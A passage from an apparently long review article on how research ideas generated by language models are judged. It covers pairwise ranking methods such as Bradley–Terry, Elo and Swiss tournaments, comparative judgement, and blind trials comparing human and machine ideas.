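For some ideas, the system also gave GPT-4 a pair of scientific concepts to combine, drawn from a map of 58 million papers. Some pairs were random, and others were chosen because a separate model predicted they would lead to well-cited papers. Ideas built on pairs chosen for predicted citations averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs and 2.41 for no pair, so choosing pairs this way did not make the ideas more interesting to these leaders.

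Interest fell as the other researcher's field got further from the leader's own. This finding and the preference for familiar hypotheses in the preprint survey don't necessarily contradict the medical school experiment, where evaluators were hardest on proposals close to their own work, because the questions were different. An endocrinologist may find more faults than anyone else in a proposal about hormones and still prefer to work on hormones.

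We can't tell from the main survey whether 25% is a good result, because it included no human ideas. The same leaders might have found 10% of their colleagues' ideas interesting, or 60%. Respondents to the preprint survey also rated only machine hypotheses, so we don't know whether senior scientists are reluctant to pursue machine ideas in particular or anyone else's ideas in general.

In a small comparison that Gu and Krenn added later, seven experienced doctoral students wrote ideas for six of the group leaders, all in fields related to physics. The students used the same kind of information the model received, and the leaders did not know the source of any idea. The team also generated new ideas with a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and took the GPT-4 ratings from the main survey.

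| Source | Ideas | Average interest | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 148 | 2.47 | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 2.50 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 160 | 2.58 | 32.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The low scores in the main survey are therefore weak evidence against machine ideas, since these leaders did not rate the students' ideas much higher. But the students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, unlike people developing research projects under normal conditions. The comparison is also too small to show that the sources are equal. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the students in the share of interesting ideas has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

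### Bias or sensible caution?

Most untested ideas fail, so a scientist who prefers those more likely to succeed may be choosing well, but the same caution can be wasteful for a funder. Suppose a safe project has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 1 unit, and a bold project has a 5% chance of producing one worth 20. The bold project is worth more on average (1.0 against 0.6), but a doctoral student who chooses it will probably finish with nothing. A funder that backs 100 independent projects of the bold kind can expect about five successes, and the chance that all of them fail is below 1%.

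For this reason, the preprint survey is poor evidence of bias. The scientists were answering about their own next paper, and they have good reasons to want that paper to work. Grant reviewers are spending a funder's money across many projects, so a penalty for novelty is more worrying in their scores. But the medical school asked evaluators about impact without telling them whether to assume that the proposal would succeed. A low score could mean that the reviewer thought the result wouldn't matter or that they didn't expect the project to produce it.

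Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. They see this as a hint of bias, suggesting that the scores would have varied more if novel proposals were truly riskier. This doesn't follow, because reviewers can agree on the value of a risky proposal, just as people can agree on what a lottery ticket is worth even though it could pay nothing or a fortune.

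Settling the question would require knowing how the marked-down ideas turned out. An early check could mislead, since other researchers may take years to cite a highly novel paper. In the meantime, funders can at least ask reviewers to score significance and the chance of success separately. They could then distinguish a proposal that scores 9 for significance and 2 for the chance of success from one that scores 5 and 6, and decide how much risk to take.

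## Pairwise comparison and tournament ranking

A 6 from a harsh reviewer can be higher praise than a 7 from a generous one. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the same judge assesses both ideas, so the judge's leniency applies to both and cancels out.

Having one judge compare two ideas removes the error due to the judge's leniency, but not the error due to the judge's individual opinion of each idea. For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. With these estimates, the error in the difference between two papers' scores has a variance of 2 × (0.24 + 1.27) = 3.02 if different reviewers score them. If one reviewer judges both, the variance is 2 × 1.27 = 2.54, which is only 16% less.

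### From wins to strengths

Someone then has to turn the judges' verdicts into a ranking. Counting wins works if every pair of ideas has met equally often. Otherwise, an idea may have a good record only because it met weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, allows for this by giving each idea i a strength s_i and assuming that

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) ÷ (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Suppose 15 judges are given three ideas for using language models in hospitals: (A) checking discharge summaries for errors, (B) rewriting the summaries in plain language, and (C) predicting which patients will soon return. Each judge compares all three pairs.

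| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | – | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Idea B | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |
| Idea C | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

The best-fitting strengths are those that make each idea's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, describe a standard way to find them. Write w for exp(s), give every idea the same w to begin with, and repeatedly apply

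new w_i = total wins of i ÷ sum over opponents j of (comparisons between i and j ÷ (w_i + w_j))

rescaling the values each time so that they add up to 1. If all three ideas start at 1/3, A's first new value is 22 ÷ (15 ÷ 2/3 + 15 ÷ 2/3) = 22 ÷ 45, or 0.49. B gets 0.33 and C gets 0.18. The next round gives 0.53, 0.31 and 0.15, and the values eventually settle at 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, a ratio of 4 : 2 : 1.

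With these values, A has a 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67% chance of beating B and a 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% chance of beating C. Over 15 comparisons with each, A's expected wins are 10 against B and 12 against C, as in the table. Real verdicts rarely match the model this closely. If we set C's strength s to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39.

*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the fit, so only the differences between strengths matter. A set of three brilliant ideas could therefore get the same strengths as a set of three poor ones.

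### Elo ratings and Swiss tournaments

The work of comparing every pair grows quickly, because N ideas form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Si and colleagues' system produced about 200 distinct ideas on one topic, which form 19,900 pairs. At ten minutes per pair, people would need more than 3,300 hours to compare them all. A machine judge is much cheaper. Ding and colleagues paid about half a cent to compare two proposals, so 19,900 comparisons would cost about $92.

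Most pairs don't need to be compared. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which used language models to compare finished papers, reports a high-quality ranking from fewer than 2% of the possible pairs.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every comparison. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

new R_A = R_A + K × (actual result − expected result)

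The actual result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. K, often 32, controls how far one result can move a rating. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An idea rated 1600 should beat one rated 1200 about 91% of the time. With K at 32, it gains about 3 points if it wins and drops about 29 if it loses.

A new idea can join an Elo ranking at any time, which suits a system that keeps generating ideas. But the ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1200, A wins their first comparison and B wins their second. B finishes about three points ahead, although each has won once. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this.

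A Swiss tournament, also borrowed from chess, has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, every idea is compared with another that has a similar number of wins so far, and the winner gets a point. Five rounds with 200 ideas take only 500 comparisons.

### A Swiss tournament for research ideas

Si and colleagues used a Swiss tournament to choose which machine ideas their human experts would review. They had found that language models were poor at predicting a paper's review scores directly but better at choosing between two papers. They tested this by rewriting ICLR 2024 conference submissions as project proposals and pairing accepted papers with rejected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that also generated the ideas, picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. An older Claude model scored 63.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.1%.

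They then ran the tournament on about 1,200 submissions and looked up the scores human reviewers had given the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers.

| Rounds played | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of top ten | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Average score of bottom ten | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

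The team chose five rounds because they gave the widest gap between the average scores of the top ten and bottom ten papers. That gap of 1.73 is probably partly luck, because it depends on only 20 papers and it narrowed after a sixth round, which should have added information. The extra rounds mainly helped to identify weak papers, since the bottom ten's average fell by 1.03 between the first round and the fifth, while the top ten's rose by only 0.14.

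The ranker did much worse on research ideas. When Si and colleagues tested whether it could tell the experts' top quarter of ideas from their bottom quarter, it was right 53.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Direct scores from the same model were right 51.7% of the time, a difference of one idea in 60. With GPT-4o, comparison did worse than direct scoring (45.0% against 50.0%). One of the researchers also chose 49 machine ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the ranker's 49.

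Part of the drop may be due to the experts, who barely agreed with each other. The 71.4% may also be too high. ICLR published its 2024 reviews and decisions months before this version of Claude came out, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses Elo ratings to decide which of its own hypotheses to develop. A scientist gives the system a research goal, and several copies of the language model Gemini with different instructions generate, criticise and improve hypotheses. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200.

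One copy of the model runs the tournament. For highly rated hypotheses, it simulates a debate between scientists before choosing a winner. To save computing, it compares the others only once and quickly. It tends to pair similar hypotheses with each other and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. Other copies combine or rewrite the winners, and each rewritten version competes as a new entry. The system also summarises what tends to win and lose, and adds this summary to its instructions for the next round.

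To test whether a higher Elo rating means a better answer, the team used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the system each question as a research goal, grouped its answers by rating in steps of 50 points, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

This is reasonable evidence that the ratings track correctness when a question has a known answer. It is much weaker evidence about hypotheses, which can be correct but trivial or already published. The 78.4% also depends on how often the system answers correctly, since a system that was nearly always right would score well even if it ranked its answers at random.

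Across 203 research goals, hypotheses generated later in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign that the system improves its own work, but caution that Elo ratings are not an independent measure of truth. The system learns from its own tournament what tends to win, so later hypotheses may be rated higher partly because they fit the judge's preferences better.

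Expert rankings gave only weak evidence that Co-Scientist's answers were better than those of other models. For 11 research goals, the experts who had set the goals ranked answers from Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a given model would average 2.36 or better about 40% of the time by chance.

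The team also tested some hypotheses in the laboratory, but experts had picked these from near the top of the rankings. Finding out whether Elo predicts success would require testing low-rated hypotheses too. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), which presents a similar system for biology, makes a more modest claim for its Elo ratings. It uses them to select four hypotheses per round for testing on patient data, and treats the ratings only as relative preferences about what to test first.

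### Comparing school essays

Education researchers have studied pairwise comparison by people in much more detail, under the name comparative judgement. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, which is far higher than the reliability of research proposal reviews.

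The method was adaptive, meaning that it used earlier results to pair essays that seemed similar in quality. Researchers usually calculate the reliability of such a ranking as

reliability = (variance of estimated strengths − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of estimated strengths

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that this figure can exceed 0.8 with adaptive pairing even when the verdicts are random.

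A Swiss tournament shows how this can happen. Suppose 32 ideas are equally good and a judge decides every comparison by tossing a coin. Because each round pairs ideas with the same record, after five rounds exactly one idea has five wins and one has none. The unbeaten idea also appears to have beaten strong opponents, since they had won their earlier matches too. It rarely meets an idea with a poor record, so little can correct the mistake. The estimated strengths spread out, and the formula treats most of the spread as real differences in quality.

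*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) gives the same warning about Swiss tournaments, and reports that one company made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns. Random pairing is safer and still practical. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 200 ideas, that is 1,000 comparisons, or 5% of all pairs.

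Comparative judgement may work for reasons other than the comparing itself. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), used 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared random pairs of the essays, and 17 other markers had given every essay an ordinary mark. For each pair, Benton and Gallacher created an artificial comparison by checking which essay one of the markers had scored higher. The artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments about as well as the real ones did.

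They concluded that the benefit comes from collecting many judgments of each essay and combining them with a statistical model, which can also be done with marks. Comparison took more than 20 minutes of examiners' time per essay, about as long as having three people mark it, but predicted other results only about as well as two markers did.

Other studies are more favourable to pairwise comparison. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites research in which people's comparisons of texts gave more reliable measurements than experts' direct ratings, but it also says that studies of one method often fail to test the other properly.

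### How a ranking can mislead

A judge may favour an idea because of its position. When Gottweis and colleagues used a simple prompt, their machine judge tended to prefer whichever hypothesis came second, and the simulated debate greatly reduced this bias. An easy precaution is to ask again with the order reversed and record a tie if the verdict changes. Machine judges' verdicts can also depend on the wording of the question, and reversing the order won't fix that.

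Ties usually count as half a win for each idea. This makes sense if the judge thinks the ideas are equally good, but a judge who doesn't understand either idea may also call a tie, so the two cases are worth recording separately.

A group's preferences can also be circular, even when each judge's are consistent. Suppose five of the 15 judges in the hospital example rank the ideas A, B, C, another five rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 10 to 5. Every idea has 15 wins, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal strengths and predicts an even chance for every pair. The judges may disagree strongly, perhaps because some care about novelty and others about patients, but the strengths alone don't show this.

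A ranking also needs enough comparisons to connect all the ideas. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) describes a system that compares only a sample of pairs but includes every paper. Even then, if A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the results don't show whether A is better than C. An idea that wins every comparison causes another problem, because the model's fit keeps improving as the idea's estimated strength increases, without limit.

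Even with enough links, rating gaps are unreliable when they are based on few comparisons. *AInstein* (2025), which tests whether language models can solve research problems from memory, reports Elo ratings from two separate sets of comparisons. In one, with about 20 comparisons per system, the leading model was 180 points ahead of a rival, which implies it would win 74% of the time. In the other, it led by 26 points, which implies 54%.

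A ranking can show whether the winner is good only if it includes ideas of known quality, no matter how many comparisons are made. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, compared machine ideas with ideas taken from accepted and rejected ICLR 2025 papers and placed the machine ideas between the two groups. This at least gives readers a familiar reference point, as long as the judge is not reacting to differences in how the ideas are written.

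### When to compare and when to score

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested direct scoring and pairwise comparison on the same 232 ICLR 2025 papers. It used GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, and gave it only titles and abstracts. The correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.42 for direct scoring, 0.41 for Elo ratings, and only 0.08 for an eight-round Swiss tournament.

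Direct scoring made slightly better decisions than Elo when Huang and Zhou tested both on all 11,513 scored submissions and set each method's cut-off to reject the right share of papers. Elo had seemed much better in the original test on 232 papers because the model's direct scores were too high across the board. Of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, direct scoring put only 4.3% below 6, compared with 66.4% for Elo. On the same 232 papers, averaging five direct scores cost as much as running the Elo ranking and raised the correlation to 0.48.

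In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), two language models judged replies to people seeking advice. On certain traits, their verdicts correlated at 0.71 when they compared replies directly, but only at 0.36 when they scored each reply separately. The result may not apply to other judges or questions. No single method did best on all three models that Huang and Zhou tried.

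Comparison makes most sense when there are a fixed number of places to fill and judges use the scale differently. Laboratories that allocate time on scientific instruments are in this position, since they will give out the time however good the applications are. Ding and colleagues had a language model compare every pair of proposals in 20 rounds of applications to a neutron research facility in Tennessee. Its rankings correlated with those of human reviewers at about 0.2 to 0.8, though the team raised these figures somewhat by using each ranking to break ties in the other. Neither ranking predicted well which accepted proposals would lead to publications. For one instrument, the model scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47 on a measure where a random order would score about 0.5.

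Scores are better than pairwise comparisons for deciding whether any of the ideas deserve funding, or for comparing this year's ideas with last year's. They also keep novelty, significance and feasibility separate, while a single verdict on which idea is better mixes them. If the main worry is leniency and each judge has scored enough ideas, the organiser can estimate each judge's leniency and subtract it from their scores.

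A reviewer who reads several proposals can easily score each one and then rank the batch. The scores show when the whole batch is weak, and the ranking helps separate proposals with the same score. In Huang and Zhou's test, 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest direct score.

Comparisons between ideas of very similar quality will remain unreliable. Huang and Zhou's Elo ranking put two papers in the same order as the human reviewers 64.5% of the time overall, and more than 75% when the reviewers' scores were at least four points apart. The leading ideas in a tournament are usually much closer than that. If repeating the tournament with new pairings changes the winner, treating the leading group as tied is safer.

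## Blind trials of human ideas against machine ideas

To compare machine ideas with a researcher's, experts have to judge both together without knowing who or what wrote them. A tournament among machine ideas alone can't provide this comparison. Si and colleagues ran the first large trial of this kind in 2024. The machine ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June of that year, so the result applies to a model that is now more than two years old.

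### The 2024 trial

The human ideas came from 49 researchers who work on language technology, most of them doctoral students. Each chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer coding, and had ten days to write one idea, which took 5.5 hours on average. Each earned $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas each earned another $1,000. All the ideas had to concern prompting, which means changing the instructions a model receives rather than the model itself, because such projects need few resources and the team wanted to test some of the ideas later.

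The machine ideas covered the same topics in the same numbers as the human ideas, including 11 on factual accuracy and 4 on mathematics. For each topic, the system collected up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, each time with ten papers chosen at random from the most relevant. The top-ranked ideas from the Swiss tournament entered the trial. A third group contained the 49 machine ideas that Si had picked by hand. The paper discloses that Si expected the machine ideas to win, while the other two researchers expected no difference.

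A language model put every proposal into the same style, and 79 experts then wrote 298 reviews. Each expert read two to seven ideas, including at least one from a person and one from the machine. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas | Machine ideas | Machine ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
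| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The experts rated the machine ideas about 0.8 points more novel. The average idea in every group scored below 6, the rating for an idea that is probably new enough for a paper.

The difference in feasibility was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the machine ideas were "slightly weaker on feasibility". They don't show that the two groups were equally feasible either. Judging by the published spread of scores, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.3 points in favour of the machine ideas.

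### Reviews, ideas or reviewers?

Statistical tests usually assume that the data points are independent, but reviews are not. Two reviews of the same good idea will both tend to have high scores, and so will two reviews by the same generous reviewer. Si and colleagues therefore analysed the scores in three ways. They treated each review as a separate data point, then averaged the scores for each idea, and then calculated the difference between each reviewer's average scores for machine and human ideas.

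| Difference from human ideas | By review | By idea | By reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points | 109–119 per group | 49 per group | 65–70 reviewers |
| Novelty, machine ideas | 0.80 (p < 0.01) | 0.76 (p = 0.03) | 0.94 (p < 0.01) |
| Excitement, machine ideas | 0.64 (p = 0.04) | 0.62 (p = 0.08) | 0.73 (p = 0.01) |
| Overall, machine ideas | 0.17 (p = 1.00) | 0.14 (p = 1.00) | 0.24 (p = 0.36) |
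| Overall, picked by a person | 0.66 (p = 0.04) | 0.63 (p = 0.06) | 0.66 (p = 0.01) |

The p-values include a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of comparisons, because testing more scales raises the chance of finding a difference by luck.

Counting every review separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each idea has k reviews, and a single review has reliability r, then n reviews carry about as much information as

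n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. The machine ideas had 109 reviews, or about 2.2 per idea. With a reliability of 0.3, these are worth about 80 independent reviews. The correction is modest here because reviewers of the same idea agreed so little. It would matter far more if 20 people had reviewed each of five ideas.

Averaging by idea treats the ideas as the sample, so it is the natural way to test whether the system's next idea is likely to look more novel than a researcher's. But a machine idea might score well because it happened to get generous reviewers. The analysis by reviewer removes that problem by comparing each reviewer's scores only with that reviewer's other scores, though it treats two reviewers of the same idea as independent. The novelty result holds in all three analyses and in mixed-effects models, which can account for ideas and reviewers at once. The excitement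 result is less secure because it is no longer significant when the ideas are the data points.

None of these analyses can show that ideas from language models in general are more novel than researchers' ideas, because all the machine ideas came from one system.

### What the overall score rewarded

The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so reviewers did see differences in feasibility but gave them almost no weight in the overall score. A funder that ranked these ideas by overall score would therefore do little to select for feasibility.

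The machine ideas led by 0.8 points on novelty but by only 0.17 overall. Overall scores closely followed novelty scores, and their correlation and spread would predict an overall lead of about 0.6. Some of the shortfall may be chance, but reviewers also complained that machine ideas were vague about implementation, left out obvious comparisons, or misused datasets. One plan called for retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the instructions had asked for feasible projects. Reviewers more often described the human ideas as small steps from existing work that would probably succeed.

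The ideas that Si picked by hand led by 0.66 overall, close to the 0.73 predicted from their novelty. Perhaps a person can spot faulty plans and leave them out.

### One idea against thousands

Each of the 49 researchers submitted one idea, while the machine ideas were the best-ranked of thousands. In a survey after the trial, the researchers placed their ideas, on average, near the middle of the ideas they had worked on before, at about the top 43%. Of the 49, 37 had thought of their idea on the spot. Anyone with a promising idea also had a good reason to save it for their own paper.

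A simple calculation shows how much selection can add. Suppose the quality of a system's ideas follows a bell curve, and a selector picks the one it scores highest. If the selector's scores have a correlation ρ with true quality, the chosen idea will on average be better than a typical one by

gain = ρ × m

standard deviations. Here m is how far the best of N independent draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For 200 draws it is about 2.75. A perfect selector would gain all of that. A poor one, with a correlation of only 0.2, would still gain 0.2 × 2.75 = 0.55 standard deviations.

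| Ideas to choose from | m | Gain if ρ = 0.2 | Gain if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.55 | 1.37 |

The 200 distinct ideas on each topic were not independent, because one model wrote them all from the same papers. Even if they were equivalent to only 50 independent ideas, the poor selector would still gain 0.45.

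In the trial, the system entered about seven ideas per topic rather than one. The top seven of 200 average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the poor selector would gain 0.44 standard deviations. If the true quality of the ideas had a standard deviation of one point, that would be 0.44 points, more than half the lead in novelty. But the ranker may have been worse than the poor selector. It barely beat guessing when the team compared its choices with the experts' scores, and it ranked proposals by quality rather than novelty. Selection by the machine could therefore account for almost none of the lead or for a large part of it.

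Selection by a person seems to have mattered more. The ideas Si chose scored about half a point higher overall than those the ranker chose, which scored only 0.14 points higher than the human ideas.

A fair contest would give both sides the same number of attempts and have the same judges choose among them. For example, each researcher could list 20 short ideas, the system could produce 20 on the same topic, and a panel that didn't know the source could choose one from each list for its author to develop. To compare typical ideas, the organisers could skip selection and draw one at random from each list. To compare the best ideas from each side, they would need to set top machine ideas against published work. Si and colleagues planned such a test, and in July 2024 they stored machine ideas on 23 topics from a forthcoming conference, before anyone knew which papers it would accept.

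In their survey of evaluation methods, Zhang and colleagues describe this unequal contest as a comparison between two ways of generating and selecting ideas, and they ask future studies to report how many ideas each side produced and how it chose among them. The contest is still useful in practice, because a laboratory head who can either ask a colleague for an idea or run such a system has no reason to limit the system's attempts when extra ones take little effort. This trial suggests that experts would probably find the system's idea more novel but not clearly better overall. The idea might also turn out to copy earlier work that the reviewers had missed. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* that when 43 researchers carried out ideas from both sources, the scores of the machine ideas fell further and the gap closed.

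### Comparing whole sets of ideas

A reader may find one machine idea original, then find that the next ten closely resemble it. Scores for single ideas don't measure this repetition.

In the 2024 trial, the system's prompt listed the titles of all its earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them, but it still did. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its text-similarity score against any earlier idea was above 0.8. New ideas became rarer with every batch, and the total levelled off at about 200 out of 4,000, so another 4,000 attempts would have added few candidates for the ranker to choose from. The figure of 200 depends on the threshold, which the researchers set after looking at examples. We also can't compare it with a human figure, because nobody has asked a researcher for 4,000 ideas on one topic.

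Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and machines produce. They took 11,683 papers from three AI conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and had a language model summarise the motivation and method of each. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked each for an idea. Finally, a language model sorted all the motivations into seven categories and all the methods into another seven.

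The machine ideas connected existing work more often than the human ideas did. What the team calls a bridge motivation, meaning that separate lines of work ought to be joined, appeared in 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the machine ideas, depending on the model. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing approaches made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the machine ideas.

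A bridge version of the discharge-summary idea would start from the observation that research on fact-checking and research on hospital records have developed separately. A narrower version might start from one known fault, such as a model copying doses from an outdated prescription, and replace the step that causes it. When the team reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.4% of the human ideas. It was "replace" in 0.9% of the machine ideas and 9.1% of the human ones.

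The team measured how evenly each source used the seven categories with

normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log 7

where p is the share of ideas in a category. It is 1 if all seven are equally common and 0 if every idea falls into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76. Nearly all of this gap seems to come from the bridge category. For the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 40% of the ideas would have to change category to match the human distribution, and its excess of bridge motivations is also 40 percentage points.

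Part of the difference may come from the task. The instructions told the models to find gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages connecting them. Rewording the instructions made little difference and longer summaries of the papers didn't help, but the models still had only those summaries to work from. The human authors had years of experience and failed experiments to draw on. Their ideas had also survived testing and peer review, and the summaries of those ideas came from finished papers, whose authors can sharpen the motivation once they know the results. A fairer comparison would use ideas that researchers write down before starting work. Bridge ideas can also be very good.

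Studies disagree on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, produce more varied ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that switching reasoning on made two models' ideas less varied. The share of bridge motivations rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for one and from 52.2% to 59.1% for the other. In a preprint, Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses than other models, about as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. The two studies used different models and different measures. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, but ideas on many subjects can still follow the same pattern. Every model in that study, including the reasoning models, proposed that an expected effect does not exist much less often than the human authors, who did so in about 0.8% of their papers.

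Giving each copy of a model a different topic seems to make its research proposals more diverse. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write proposals from papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with human papers from 2026. Their diversity score is high when a proposal shares few features with its nearest neighbours in the set. In the field of machine learning systems, one model scored 49% when it chose its own topics and 83% when the team assigned them, while the human papers scored 85%. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because there were 300 proposals and more than 5,000 papers, and a paper is more likely to have a near neighbour in a larger set.

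### Few trials have followed

No one appears to have repeated the 2024 trial with a newer model, or to have run a trial of similar size in another field with new ideas written by researchers. The closest studies are smaller or address a different question.

One partial replication supports the novelty result. In *AInstein*, 20 AI researchers compared machine solutions to research problems with the solutions in papers submitted to a 2026 conference, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the machine's solution more original in 65.2% of comparisons and more likely to solve the problem in 73.5%. Their feasibility ratings did not differ significantly. The machine solutions had been repeatedly criticized and revised, but had not been selected from thousands of candidates.

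This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The significance test treated every comparison as independent, although each researcher made several. The experts' preference for the machine's solutions is also slightly worrying, because the papers' authors had developed and tested their solutions, while nobody had tried the machine's. Either the machine's solutions really were better, or experts can't tell from short descriptions what will work.

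Other experts preferred human research questions to machine ones in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026). The study used a language model to reconstruct the questions behind 746 computer science papers, and had models write questions from the same background. The experts found many of the machine questions too narrow or too closely tied to one earlier paper. As in the study of bridge ideas, the human questions had the benefit of hindsight, because they came from finished work.

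Zhong and colleagues also ran a blind review, in which 11 reviewers read 96 machine proposals and 96 papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 38.5 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was widest for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50.4 and the papers 70.7. This result doesn't contradict the 2024 trial, because the review form had no separate score for novelty and the human work was papers rather than new ideas. The papers also had an advantage because people had already dropped the projects that failed. The reviewers identified most of the machine proposals as machine-written, so the review was largely not blind in practice.

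There is even less evidence from outside AI research. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had researchers and three models from 2024 and 2025 write one-page plans for eight projects. Four reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. The comparison was fairer than most because each model had only one attempt per project. But experts had already set the title and goal of every project, so the trial tested planning rather than novelty. The human average also has a margin of error of about half a point because there were only eight human plans. Gu and Krenn's small comparison of machine ideas with those of doctoral students, mostly in physics, found no significant difference in how interesting the ideas were.

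Many researchers now work with a model rather than compete against one. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 proposals by student teams that used AI with 34 by teams that did not. Reviewers saw no significant difference in quality. However, the two kinds of team tackled the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions could have hidden whether AI made the proposals better or worse.

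*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected far more blind judgments than any of these trials, but it included no human ideas. In the study, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between ideas from 14 models and several research systems built on top of models. One system built on DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 177 Elo points above the plain model, which implies that it would beat the model about 73% of the time. The other systems built on the same model were rated below it, so it is risky to generalise from one system. The study can't show whether even the winner is as good as a researcher. Adding a few dozen human ideas to the same comparisons would have given the whole ranking a human reference point.

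## When judges know or guess that a machine wrote the idea

Removing the author's name does not make a trial blind if judges can tell from the proposals who or what wrote them. In Zhong and colleagues' review, the judges recognised most of the machine proposals. A judge who recognises a machine idea may score it higher or lower for that reason alone. This is the label effect, a change in the rating of the same text caused by what the judge knows or believes about who or what wrote it.

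### How authorship leaks

The most obvious clue to an idea's source is an explicit label, such as an author's name or a statement about the use of AI. Organisers can usually leave it out.

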